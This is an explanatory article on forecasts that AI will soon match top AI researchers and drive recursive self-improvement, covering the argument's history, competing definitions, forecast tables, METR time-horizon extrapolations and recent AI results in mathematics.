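# Predictions of near-term superhuman AI and of AI systems that speed up the building of their successors

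## What the prediction says and what its terms mean

Many AI developers, researchers and commentators predict that artificial intelligence will surpass the best human scientists within a few years. Most of them base this prediction on AI's potential to do AI research. Building AI is intellectual work, so an AI that is good enough at intellectual work could do it. A company could then run many copies of that AI to build a better one, which could in turn build its own successor. People in the field call this process recursive self-improvement, or RSI, and they disagree about how far and how fast it would go.

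The podcast host Dwarkesh Patel made an unusually specific version of the prediction on 13 November in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026). Earlier in the year he would have said superintelligence was most of a decade away. After watching how fast AI advanced in mathematics, he now thinks AI systems as good as the best humans at AI research are a couple of years off, possibly a couple of months. He expects these systems to then make so much progress in a single year that by 2030 AI will at least equal the best human experts in every field. Eleven days later, in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), he estimated that this year of progress would match the progress from GPT-3 to GPT-6, two OpenAI models about six years apart.

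Patel calls the end point superintelligence. Other writers reserve that word for an AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every intellectual field. The two usages are close, because no human would match a single system that equalled the best physicist, the best chemist and the best lawyer. But a forecast of superintelligence in Patel's sense is easier to fulfil.

### The argument in five steps

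Written out, the argument is a chain:

1. An AI system comes to match the best human AI researchers at all of their work. Such a system is an automated AI researcher.
2. Its owner runs many copies of it, each working faster than a person.
3. With so much added labour, AI research speeds up.
4. The faster research produces a better AI, which takes over the research, and the cycle repeats.
5. The AI that comes out of this process goes on to surpass humans in other fields.

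Much of the prediction's force comes from its second step, because AI models can be copied. A human researcher takes decades to raise and educate, and nobody can duplicate one. A trained AI model is a very large file of numbers, so anyone who has the file and enough chips can run two copies of it or a thousand.

The steps can fail for different reasons. The copies might cost too much to run. A thousand new researchers might get in one another's way, or have to wait for the computing power to test their ideas. The difficulty of finding improvements might grow faster than the AI's ability to find them. An AI that is superb at AI research might also be mediocre at biology.

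That last worry depends on how the fifth step is supposed to work, and supporters have two accounts of it, either of which could be right without the other. In Patel's account, the automated researcher builds a successor more general than itself. He argues that learning algorithms work well outside the task they were invented for. His example is the transformer, the neural-network design behind current language models. Its inventors wanted to beat the best existing translation systems, and the design turned out to be good at continuing text and generating images as well. In *When AI builds itself*, written for Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark expect a more direct route, in which the skills an AI needs for AI research would transfer to the rest of science.

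### From one machine to a laboratory

The core of the argument is about sixty years old. The British statistician I. J. Good (1966, usually cited as 1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Because designing machines is one of those activities, Good argued, such a machine could design even better machines, and "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'". He concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it.

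Good also thought that such a machine would more likely than not be built within the twentieth century, in a passage that the novelist Vernor Vinge reproduces in *Technological Singularity*. That didn't happen, but it doesn't refute Good's argument, which claims only that the explosion follows if someone builds the machine. Good starts with superintelligence, a machine that already beats everyone at everything, whereas the five steps above start with an AI that equals the best people in one occupation. The current argument therefore also has to explain how AI would reach superintelligence from there.

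The phrase "recursive self-improvement" came later. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) calls its origin unclear, but says that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, popularised it and plausibly coined it in work from 2001 and 2008. The philosopher Toby Ord also credits him with the phrase in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Yudkowsky uses a close variant, "recursive self-enhancement", in the opening pages of *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001). He lists it as one reason why AI might pass the human level very quickly, along with the ability to add hardware and the speed of transistors compared with neurons.

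Yudkowsky had in mind a kind of machine he named a seed AI. LessWrong's *Seed AI*, an entry on the web forum where many of these ideas developed, describes it as a program that repeatedly rewrites its own source code without human help. It might start with very little intelligence and reach or pass the human level after many rounds of rewriting, all within a single program.

The version that people argue about in 2026 takes place in a company. Dean Ball, a policy writer now at OpenAI, set it out in February in Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*. He expected the effective workforce of each leading AI laboratory to grow within a year or two from a few thousand to tens of thousands and then hundreds of thousands, nearly all of them AI systems. Anthropic likewise describes an expanding "virtual lab" of AI systems, with humans mostly overseeing and checking the work. The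 AI systems would write code, run experiments and train a new model, as human AI researchers do now. Ord uses "recursive self-improvement" both for a program that edits its own files and for an AI that builds an entirely new system.

The shift from picturing a program that rewrites its own code to picturing a laboratory matters because a laboratory needs chips, electricity and data, and has to wait for its experiments to finish. A program that only had to rewrite its own code could in principle improve as fast as it could work out the changes.

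### Geniuses by the million

Before Einstein's name came into the argument, other people had compared AI to large numbers of geniuses. A comment under *The case for AGI by 2030*, an article on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who compared the AI of the near future to a new state of highly intelligent people appearing on the world stage, a "country of geniuses". Amodei's geniuses could work on anything. A closer precursor of the five-step argument appears in the blurb for a podcast on *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI automates AI research within a few years. The blurb, which survives on Web Directions' *AI 2027* page, includes the phrase "automated Ilyas researching AI progress". The phrase describes copies of an AI researcher, evidently OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever, who improve AI.

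Adam Brown taught general relativity at Stanford and now leads a team at Google DeepMind that works on scientific reasoning. On 3 June 2026 he gave a lecture at the Perimeter Institute, a centre for theoretical physics, which the institute's archive lists as Brown (2026), *Artificial General Intelligence and the Future of Physics*. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 reported on the lecture in *Hinton盛赞，Gemini核心贡献者演讲* (2026), under a headline that attributes to Brown a prediction of billions of superhuman AI Einsteins.

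According to the outlet, Brown bases his reasoning on the history of computer chess. At first, a computer that could play a sensible move was a marvel. Then computers became tools for particular jobs such as endgames. Later, for a while, the strongest player in the world was a grandmaster working with a machine. Today the grandmaster does best not to intervene. Brown sees no physical or logical reason why ability should stop at the human level, and in chess it did not. If science goes the same way, he expects fully autonomous AI scientists first and some kind of AI Einstein afterwards. He told the audience he could not predict what would follow, which is hard to reconcile with a headline figure in the billions. The analogy also leaves much unsettled, because chess has fixed rules and an undisputed winner, and research often has neither.

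People in these discussions also use Einstein as a test of originality. Brown's earlier video *How Far Are We From An Artificial Einstein?* discusses whether an AI could invent general relativity from the physics of the early twentieth century, and Patel proposes a similar test with an AI that has read nothing written after 1700. This use of Einstein is easy to confuse with the first, but a very large workforce of competent AI scientists might still include none as original as Einstein.

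### Why the loop does not need an Einstein

The five steps require less than an Einstein-level system, one that matches the most original human scientists even in choosing questions and forming new theories. Step one requires only an automated AI researcher, which need not be any good at physics. Forecasters build this difference into their milestones. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz explains in *Quickly, There's No Time* that the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, forecasts a "Superhuman AI Researcher", which can take over AI research in a narrow sense, separately from a "Top-Expert-Dominating AI", which could automate all white-collar work. On this view, people reach the second by using the first.

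Supporters add that AI research requires less originality than physics. Patel argues that AI companies want recipes that measurably improve a model, and that the past 15 years of progress required little new theory. In The Decoder's *Anthropic co-founder maps out how recursive AI improvement could outpace the humans*, Jack Clark calls most AI research "meat and potatoes" engineering: scaling things up, debugging, adjusting settings. Anthropic's piece, which Clark co-wrote, makes the same point. It names the transformer and the mixture-of-experts model, a network that uses only some of its parts for each input, as rare "eureka" moments that came years apart. Between them, researchers made a system bigger, saw what broke and fixed it. Clark is therefore a source for both statements. He works for a company with a large stake in the answer, though he is also in a position to know what the daily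 work looks like.

Favaro and Clark acknowledge that humans at Anthropic still decide which problems to work on, which results to trust and when to give up on an approach, and that these decisions may be the most important part of the work. They say it is unclear whether present training methods can produce such judgment. But they argue that progress would compound even if humans kept making these decisions, because each person could direct far more of the remaining work.

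The reply is reasonable, but it supports a weaker claim than the one in the five steps. An automated AI researcher by definition does *all* the work of the best people, including choosing the problems. If superintelligence requires another idea as large as the transformer, then step one requires an AI that can have such ideas, and the bar for the automated researcher rises towards Einstein's level within its own field. The bar stays where Patel and Clark put it if incremental gains are enough. How much originality AI research will still need is one of the main questions the prediction depends on.

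### How people build a model, and what the computing power is for

AI researchers, whether human or AI, are trying to improve large language models, which Brown likes to say people grow rather than program. In the first stage, pre-training, engineers take a network of artificial neurons with random connections and have it repeatedly guess the next word of a text. Training strengthens the connections that lead to right guesses and weakens those that lead to wrong ones. According to Brown's milestones, as relayed by 机器之心, the model produces gibberish after a million words. Somewhere between tens of millions and billions of words, it begins to write stiff but grammatical sentences, and after tens of trillions, roughly the whole internet, it can hold a conversation about almost anything. In the second stage, post-training, which Brown compares to finishing school, engineers teach the model to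 be helpful and polite instead of merely continuing the text.

All of this consumes computing power, which the field calls compute. A laboratory uses it in three ways that bear on the argument:

- Training compute produces the finished model.
- Experimental compute goes into testing research ideas, usually on smaller models, before anyone risks them in a large training run.
- Inference compute runs a finished model, whether for a paying customer or for the laboratory's own research.

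The copies in step two run on inference compute. Dean Ball notes in Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron* that Anthropic's automated software engineering, experiment design, data generation and analysis all use it. But testing the copies' ideas requires experimental compute, and the successor in step four requires training compute. While a chip is being used for one of these jobs, it is not available for the others.

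AI models improve with more compute and with better methods, and algorithmic efficiency measures how good the methods are. Cunningham and colleagues define it as the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability, so a new method that halves the compute doubles the efficiency. Their example is GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model. By 2026, better algorithms had cut the training compute needed to match its text prediction by a factor of 700, or about 2.5 times a year on average. GPT-2 is small and old, and they warn that a fuller account would also consider practical abilities and whether a method helps large models as much as small ones.

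According to 机器之心, Brown thinks such refinements contributed more to the last decade's progress than the growth of compute did, although the compute behind leading models grew about fourfold a year. The two are hard to separate. Cunningham and colleagues point out that algorithmic progress has historically depended on growing compute, so it might not continue at the same rate if the supply of chips stopped growing.

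### Automation, acceleration and explosion

"Recursive self-improvement" has no settled meaning, so people often misunderstand each other when they use it. Ord applies the term very broadly, including to cases where humans still do almost all the work and cases where the gains soon taper off. Anthropic reserves it for an AI that designs and develops its own successor entirely on its own. *What happens if AI becomes its own successor?* (2026), from the radio programme Marketplace, uses it to mean that AI more or less builds itself and a rapid explosion in capabilities follows, which makes the argument's conclusion part of the definition. The technologist Ramez Naam complains about the same range of meanings in his sceptical essay *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*

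Ball distinguishes weak recursion from strong recursion. Weak recursion occurs when a technology is an important input to making more and better versions of itself, as when smiths used iron tools to make iron. He regards this as the historical norm. Strong recursion occurs when a technology can plan and carry out the development of its successor by itself, which as far as anyone knows has never happened. In November 2026, Ball saw ample evidence of weak recursion at the AI companies and almost no evidence of strong recursion. The distinction is based on who does the work and doesn't address how fast the work goes.

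Cunningham and colleagues define terms that separate the two questions. *Automatability* means that AI can, on its own, make technological improvements at least as good as those of human researchers, at equal cost. Full automation would also require replacing those researchers, which a company might not do for years because of regulation or slowness. *Self-sustaining acceleration* means that AI is enough to make AI progress speed up while all outside inputs, such as human labour and training compute, stay constant. They define an *intelligence explosion* strictly, as capability that goes to infinity in a finite time.

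A made-up example shows how much these differ. A laboratory has a fixed staff and a fixed stock of chips, and we track some measure of its AI's capability.

| Time for each successive doubling | What is happening |
|---|---|
| 12 months, 15, 19, 24 … | Progress slows down |
| 12 months, 12, 12, 12 … | Steady exponential growth |
| 12 months, 6, 4, 3 … | Self-sustaining acceleration, with no explosion in the strict sense |
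| 12 months, 6, 3, 1.5 … | Intelligence explosion in the strict sense |

In the last row, the doubling times add up to 24 months, so in theory infinitely many doublings happen within two years. In the row above it (12 months divided by one, two, three, four and so on), the doublings also speed up, but their total duration grows without limit, so capability is finite on every date. Ord highlights this intermediate kind of growth because the equations economists usually apply to the problem leave it out.

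Full automation is compatible with every row, including the first. A laboratory with no humans will still slow down if the difficulty of finding new ideas rises fast enough. Good overlooks this possibility when he writes "unquestionably", and Cunningham and colleagues cite his sentence as an example of the mistake. Acceleration does not require full automation either, since their definition holds human labour constant, but not necessarily at zero. A fixed team of people with continually improving AI assistants could in principle be enough.

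Ord doubts that anyone working on these models expects capability to become infinite. He takes the vertical line on the graph as a sign that something outside the model must take over before that point. Most people who predict an intelligence explosion mean something looser, a very rapid rise in capability that is driven by AI's own research and eventually levels off. It could level off far above the human level or only slightly above where it began, and the strict definition does not help determine which.

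## Forecasts of when AI will surpass the best researchers

Forecasts of when AI will be able to do all the work of the best AI researchers range from a few months away to the middle of the century. People who work at AI companies or follow them closely mostly predict 2027 or 2028. Experts in large surveys give dates about twenty years later, though they are usually asked about a more demanding milestone.

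The AI Futures Project publishes the most detailed forecasts, and in November 2026 it made them earlier. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now think that a Superhuman AI Researcher will probably arrive in 2027. A company has such a system once it would rather work with AI researchers alone than with the world's best human researchers and no AI. This test is slightly easier than matching the best people at everything, because many copies of an AI could pass it together while remaining worse than humans at some part of the job. The forecast changed mainly because METR, an independent organisation that measures AI capabilities, estimated that Anthropic's AI progress had roughly doubled in speed. Mowshowitz considers the new date a little too early and puts the chance for 2027 somewhat under 50%.

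Other November statements are harder to score. On 22 November, after a mathematician at Anthropic claimed a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, wrote that AI models are "clearly going to be intelligent enough to automate all of AI research". The passage, quoted in Hindustan Times' *Meta's AI chief talks about superintelligence, even as Muse models trail rivals*, gives neither a date nor a probability. Wang comes closest to a date in a remark, quoted by Raj (2026) in *Superintelligence is arriving*, that what humanity does "over the next year" will have great consequence. On the same day, according to Mint's *Elon Musk says 'super intelligence has arrived' as Meta AI chief warns*, Musk declared that superintelligence was already here, but he offered no criterion for checking the claim.

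Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, described an automated AI researcher by March 2028 as an internal goal and added that the company might fail completely to reach it, according to HotNews.ro's *Expertul în AI care a făcut o previziune sumbră* (2026). OpenAI repeated the target in September 2026. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) published a more cautious projection the same month in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, writing that "some tentative extrapolations" have AI completing months-long AI research projects by mid-2028. The paper's 22 authors include OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's Jack Clark, who had given his own odds in May in the interview with The Decoder.

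Surveys reach people with less of a stake. The Forecasting Research Institute questions a standing panel of AI experts and superforecasters (people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments). *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives its latest results. Anyone can submit a forecast on the website Metaculus. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) reports a 2023 survey of 2,778 published AI researchers by the research group AI Impacts. The table also includes the blogger Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027* but is less confident than most of his collaborators, as he explains in *My AI Opinions* (Astral Codex Ten).

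| Forecaster | Stated | Milestone | Date and probability | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patel | Nov 2026 | AI as good as the best humans at AI research; then at every field | A couple of years, possibly months; then by 2030. No probability | None stated |
| Wang, in Hindustan Times | Nov 2026 | AI automates all of AI research | No date or probability | None stated |
| Lifland and colleagues | Nov 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher; AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks | "Likely" in 2027; 35–65% before 2028 | No substantial deliberate slowdown |
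| Mowshowitz | Nov 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | Somewhat under 50% in 2027; something close to it probable by the end of 2028 | For 2028, nobody acts to slow AI down |
| Chan and colleagues | Sept 2026 | AI completes months-long AI research projects | By mid-2028, tentatively | The trend since 2024 continues |
| Clark, in The Decoder | May 2026 | AI builds its successor with no human involvement | About 30% by 2027, 60% by the end of 2028 | None stated |
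| Altman, in HotNews.ro | Oct 2025 | Automated AI researcher | March 2028 | A goal |
| Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten | Undated | AI able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs | 25% by 2027, 50% by 2034, 75% by 2045 | None stated |
| Metaculus users | July 2026 | "Weakly general AI"; "first general AI system" | Medians of August 2028 and October 2032 | None stated |
| Forecasting Research Institute experts | Apr–May 2026 | AI better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | Median 2050 (superforecasters 2047) | It arrives before 2100, to which they give 80% |
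| AI Impacts respondents | 2023 | Unaided machines beat human workers at every task | 50% by 2047 | Science continues without major disruption |

### Turning a time horizon into a date

Many of the dates around 2027 and 2028 have some connection to METR's time horizons. METR gives AI models mostly software tasks and estimates how long each task takes a skilled person. A model's 50% horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) puts this horizon at 16 hours or more for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which METR evaluated in March.

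A forecaster then has to choose a target horizon and a doubling time. If the horizon doubles at a steady pace,

months to target = doubling time × log₂(target ÷ present horizon).

A work month of 167 hours is 10.4 times the model's 16-hour horizon, so reaching it would take 3.4 doublings. Chan and colleagues note that horizons at first doubled about every seven months and have doubled about every three months since 2024, while Anthropic's estimate in *When AI builds itself* is four months. A forecast for a more reliable worker can start instead from the model's 80% horizon, which is only about 3.1 hours.

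| Start (March 2026) | Doublings to 167 hours | At 4 months each | At 7 months each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 hours, 50% success | 3.4 | 14 months: May 2027 | 24 months: March 2028 |
| 3.1 hours, 80% success | 5.75 | 23 months: February 2028 | 40 months: July 2029 |

The same measurements of the same model are therefore consistent with dates more than two years apart. The choice of target horizon matters as much as the other assumptions. If an automated researcher needs a horizon of one work year, every date in the column for four-month doublings becomes 14 months later.

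Forecasters also disagree about whether the doubling time itself will shrink. Suppose each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, starting from four months. The doubling times then add up to 40 months, so models would reach every time horizon, however long, by the middle of 2029. They would reach a horizon of ten work years in about 26 months, compared with 41 if the doubling time stayed at four months. The case for shrinking is that a model may need few extra skills to go from month-long tasks to year-long ones. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026, instead predicts a return to slower doubling in 2026 or 2027. It attributes the fast growth since 2024 to reinforcement learning, in which a model tries tasks and training rewards its successes. According to the post, AI companies could expand this quickly while it used little of their computing power, but won't be able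 to once it uses a large share.

METR's measurements can't settle that disagreement now, because METR considers anything above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. To find the task length at which a model fails half the time, METR needs plenty of tasks around and beyond that length. When a model succeeds at nearly every task in the set, the estimate depends on a few results on the longest tasks, and one lucky run can move it by hours. Commenters under the forum post noticed that the 80% figures for recent models were much closer to the old trend than the 50% figures were, and one said that some METR staff suspected noise in the 50% figures. Errors in the starting point have a limited effect on the forecast, though. If the true horizon in March was 32 hours, the date moves by only one doubling time.

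More seriously, time horizons may not measure research ability. The tasks come with instructions and a way of scoring the answer, so they hardly test the judgment about problems and results that people at Anthropic still supply. METR also measures coding, which AI companies work especially hard to improve, as noted in the forum post. Chan and colleagues report that GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's research debugging problems, which experienced researchers can solve in hours or days.

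The mismatch could also make the dates too late. A month of work often splits into twenty day-long pieces, so a model that can divide the work and check each piece might not need a month-long horizon. The forum post's guess was that models would need horizons of about six months before they could double the speed of an AI company's research. METR estimated that Anthropic's progress had doubled in November 2026. A four-month doubling time from March would imply a horizon of about 64 hours at that point. If METR is right, AI became useful for research at a much shorter horizon than the post's guess.

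### From automated coder to superintelligence

The AI Futures Project now gives time horizons less weight for these reasons. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) acknowledged in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that nobody knows which time horizon would correspond to their first milestone, the Automated Coder, or whether any finite horizon would. An Automated Coder is an AI so useful that the leading company would rather dismiss its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. They forecast its arrival in three ways, using time horizons, the leading AI company's revenue, and coding uplift, which they trust most.

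The uplift method starts from AI's uplift, the number of times faster it makes a company's engineers. An uplift of 1 means no help, so the forecasters track uplift minus 1 and assume it doubles at a steady rate. Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of *AI 2027*, estimated an uplift of 2 in August and a doubling time of five months, and he estimated that the Automated Coder would require an uplift of 20. Uplift minus 1 must grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, so the Automated Coder would arrive in May 2028.

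If the other numbers are held fixed, a requirement of 32, the median in the group's full model, delays the date by less than four months. A doubling time of 3.6 months, which the group derives from surveys of Anthropic's employees, brings it forward by six. The date depends most on the present uplift, whose value is in serious dispute. Anthropic's staff reported an average of 4 in April, which would put the Automated Coder 13 months away. A METR study of developers found between 1.04 and 1.2, and even the higher figure would put it 33 months away. Neither source is neutral, since employees may overrate their tools and METR suspected that developers who expected AI to help them had stayed out of its study.

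The three methods gave similar dates, which the authors find somewhat encouraging, but they admit that they might have unconsciously chosen parameters that confirmed what they already believed. Their own medians for the Automated Coder still differed by more than two years: November 2027 for Kokotajlo, January 2029 for Brendan Halstead and January 2030 for Eli Lifland, whose 90% date was October 2070.

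In the model, once AI does the coding, people mainly contribute research taste, the skill of picking ideas and experiments that turn out to be useful. The forecasters assume that an AI's taste improves with its general capability, but they have to guess how fast it improves and how much improvement is needed. They estimate that a top researcher's taste is about four times as valuable as a median researcher's. When AI can also replace the human researchers in research taste, the company has a Superhuman AI Researcher. Its discoveries then improve both the taste and the general capability of its successors, and in the model this loop leads to an AI that beats top experts at virtually every task, and then to superintelligence.

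Forecasts of how long these later stages will last depend on what the modellers include. In the model used until August, a company could use a new method immediately. In the version in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, it must train a new AI first, which makes very fast sequences less likely. Halstead worries that there are other steps that must happen one after another and that nobody has thought to include, so in a quarter of his simulated runs he imposes a minimum of six months between the Automated Coder and the expert-beating AI. Lifland expects data shortages to delay the Automated Coder a little, but he shortens the later stages because the model omits the help AI could give in designing and making chips.

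METR's estimate for Anthropic then conflicted with the August forecasts. Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI was already making overall progress 1.7 times faster. Even the most aggressive of the three versions of the model, Kokotajlo's, had given this less than a 4% chance for November. They discarded the simulated runs that disagreed with the new figure, and the median date for the Superhuman AI Researcher in the remaining runs was February 2027. The date was later when the runs also had to match a speed-up of 1.2 in May. Simpler methods gave later dates too: July or September 2027 from a straight-line projection of research taste, late 2027 from Anthropic's figures on automated work, and mid-2028 from the uplift reported by its staff.

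The February 2027 forecast is the least trustworthy of these. Its model gave very little probability to what then happened, so one of the model's rare fast runs may be correct, or the model may be wrong. The group looked for an error but reached no firm conclusion. Its other methods avoid this problem, but they share much of the same evidence, most of it from one company. METR itself would not have been surprised by a total speed-up at Anthropic by a factor anywhere between 1.3 and 3.

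### Why surveys and insiders differ by decades

Much of the gap between the forecasts comes from differences in the questions. AI Impacts asked some respondents when machines could do every *task* better and more cheaply than people, and others when machines could do every *occupation* better and more cheaply. The combined answers gave a 50% chance by 2047 for tasks and by 2116 for occupations. Since an occupation is made up of tasks, the 69-year difference shows how much wording alone can change a forecast. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel likewise had to imagine an AI that excels in every mainly non-physical occupation, including law and medicine, while Clark and the AI Futures Project are forecasting a machine that is good at AI research.

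This difference hardly matters to someone who accepts the five-step argument, because they expect an automated AI researcher to soon produce an AI that can do the rest. Lifland and colleagues give the expert-beating AI a substantial chance of arriving in the same year as the automated researcher. A panellist who doubts the feedback loop could agree with their 2027 forecast for the automated researcher and still answer 2050 for the expert-beating AI. The surveys are therefore weaker evidence against an early automated researcher than their dates suggest, and better evidence of whether experts expect it to change everything else quickly.

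Different assumptions widen the gap between the forecasts further. Since August, the AI Futures Project has forecast what would happen if development went as fast as is technically possible, without regulation or deliberate restraint. The Forecasting Research Institute's date of 2050 assumes that such an AI arrives before 2100. The experts put the chance of that at 80%, so their unconditional chance of its arriving by 2050 is roughly 40%. Their answers also date from the spring, before the METR report, and those of AI Impacts' respondents are three years old.

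Forecasts also vary with who answers. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 and found the academics more sceptical of explosive growth than the staff of leading AI companies. They had invited 182 people, and found some of the 25 participants by searching the literature for phrases such as "recursive self-improvement" and others through personal contacts, so people already interested in the subject were more likely to take part. Company staff are also a selected group, since someone who expects little from AI has less reason to join a company that is trying to automate research. A broad survey avoids this selection but includes many people who have never thought hard about the question.

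People usually discount insiders' predictions because of their incentives. AI companies depend on investors' money, and talk of imminent superintelligence helps to raise it. But Wang asked in his post whether humans could control such systems, a question unlikely to reassure investors. The AI Futures Project has a different motive, because it campaigns for a pause and a near date makes the pause more urgent. These incentives don't show that the dates are wrong, and insiders also see things that outsiders can't, including their companies' unreleased AI models. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, complains that company staff had been describing this acceleration for months and that outsiders believed it only when METR confirmed it.

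### How earlier forecasts fared

*AI 2027* appeared in April 2025 and had AI agents automate coding and then AI research during 2027. Its authors did not all believe the date in the title. Alexander wrote in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that Kokotajlo's median had already slipped to 2028, that other members of the team had later ones, and that readers might treat the scenario as an 80th-percentile fast case. Kokotajlo's estimates have moved back and forth since:

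| Stated | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-2024 | Intelligence explosion | 2027 |
| April 2025 | Intelligence explosion | 2028 |
| Around January 2026 | Automated Coder | Late 2029 |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | Mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | Automated Coder | November 2027 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | End of 2028 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | 2027 |

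The January and April dates come from the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). In January, newspapers interpreted the later dates as a retreat, and HotNews.ro reported that the team had moved its superintelligence forecast to 2034. Ten months later, the team's forecast had returned to 2027.

The team also grades its scenario against events, and in August it judged that events were moving at 70 to 90% of the scenario's speed. At 75%, an event the scenario places a year after publication would happen after 16 months, and the Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027. The team was right about the spread of automated coding in early 2026 and roughly right that Chinese models would trail by six months. It was wrong that China would by now have merged its AI projects, that the leading company would be secure against criminal syndicates and insiders, and that the public would pay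 much more attention to AI.

Averages like this obscure how much AI is speeding up research, which is the variable that matters most. Second Thoughts, a newsletter, objected to an earlier overall grade of 65% because it came mainly from benchmark scores and data-centre construction, while the research speed-up was only 17% of what the scenario had predicted. One of the graders replied that revenue, which the newsletter had listed at 80%, had since overtaken the scenario. By November, Lifland and colleagues judged the research speed-up to be five months ahead of the scenario. Research at Anthropic may have sped up a great deal in the meantime, but some of the jump may be a correction, because the earlier grade used the team's own estimates of a quantity that few people outside the companies could observe.

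Several careful forecasts made in 2025 and early 2026 now look too slow. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher whose judgment the AI Futures Project uses in its own estimates, expected AI to speed up progress by 1.15 to 1.3 times during 2026, according to Mowshowitz. METR's central estimate of the speed-up at Anthropic is about 2 times, although its range extends down to 1.3. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), a post from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, called it unlikely that AI would complete month-long tasks with 80% reliability by the start of 2028, and expected that fully automating AI research before then would need something like a trend-breaking breakthrough. If the length of task that AI can complete with 80% reliability doubles every four months, it will reach a month in February 2028 without a breakthrough. The Forecasting Research Institute has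 acknowledged that its median expert appears to be substantially underestimating progress on benchmarks.

Lifland's record shows how hard it is to learn from these errors. His model for *AI 2027* predicted a superhuman coder in December 2028. He distrusted the model and forecast 2030 instead. In August 2026, he wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that he was glad he had done so. Three months later, he moved his median for the Superhuman AI Researcher, a harder milestone, from about 2030 to 2027.

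Anthropic has predicted "powerful AI", roughly what Amodei calls a "country of geniuses", by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* credits the company for committing to a date but argues that the prediction will probably turn out wrong.

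## How close AI systems are to the level of a great scientist

Great scientists solve hard problems, choose problems that turn out to matter, and form theories that change which questions other people ask. AI has progressed very unevenly on these abilities. In 2026, AI systems solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics. There is little evidence that they can choose good problems, and no AI has yet clearly formed a theory comparable to general relativity.

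Most of the evidence comes from mathematics, where progress has been fast. Patel recounts that in 2023 AI models could not reliably add four-digit numbers. In May 2026, an OpenAI model resolved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs of dots in a set can be exactly one unit apart. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* calls this the first time a language model resolved a somewhat famous problem. Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* reports that in July the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge used Claude Fable 5 to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a decades-old claim about which polynomial maps can be undone.

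### Navier–Stokes and the October manuscripts

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. In 2000, the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for settling whether a smooth three-dimensional flow can break down, with its speed growing without bound in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (8 September 2026) presents a proof that it can. The flow is a vortex that spirals inward, stretching and speeding up while its total energy stays finite. A smooth outside force acts on the fluid. The official problem allows such a force, so the proof answers it, but does not settle whether a fluid can break down without one.

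OpenAI also published a version in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* reported that this gave mathematicians confidence in the result, though people still have to confirm that the theorem in the code is the intended one. On 20 November, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University announced a stronger solution, according to Understanding AI.

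OpenAI's staff contributed a good deal to the proof. They had heard rumours that someone had solved two of the Clay Institute's Millennium Prize problems, so they ran a new internal model on all the open ones. For the Navier–Stokes problem, they assigned some groups of AI agents to prove that flows always stay smooth and others to find a breakdown. Nearly 100 agents then solved a similar problem about fluids without viscosity in about 50 hours. Staff took this as a sign that Navier–Stokes was the most promising target and moved agents to it from the other Millennium problems. They also used Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, to collect the most useful insights from each group and pass them to others. The successful group had about 10,000 agents and reached the proof 88 hours after the first agents started. If all of them ran for the whole period, that is about a century of continuous work for a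 single agent.

The strategy came from two mathematicians in Spain, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. As Quanta Magazine explains, they stack infinitely many "layers", each a well-behaved solution of the equations, so that the combined flow has a singularity. Each layer needs only a smooth force, but the combined force was rough, which the prize rules forbid. The AI agents apparently found a way to keep the combined force smooth. Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official description of the problem, called Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa the heroes of the story.

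Buckmaster and Alpöge had been using OpenAI's models for their work on fluids, and Buckmaster appeared to suggest that OpenAI had benefited from that work. OpenAI denies that its researchers or agents saw the work before its release, but it can't rule out that de-identified data from the pair's usage helped improve its models.

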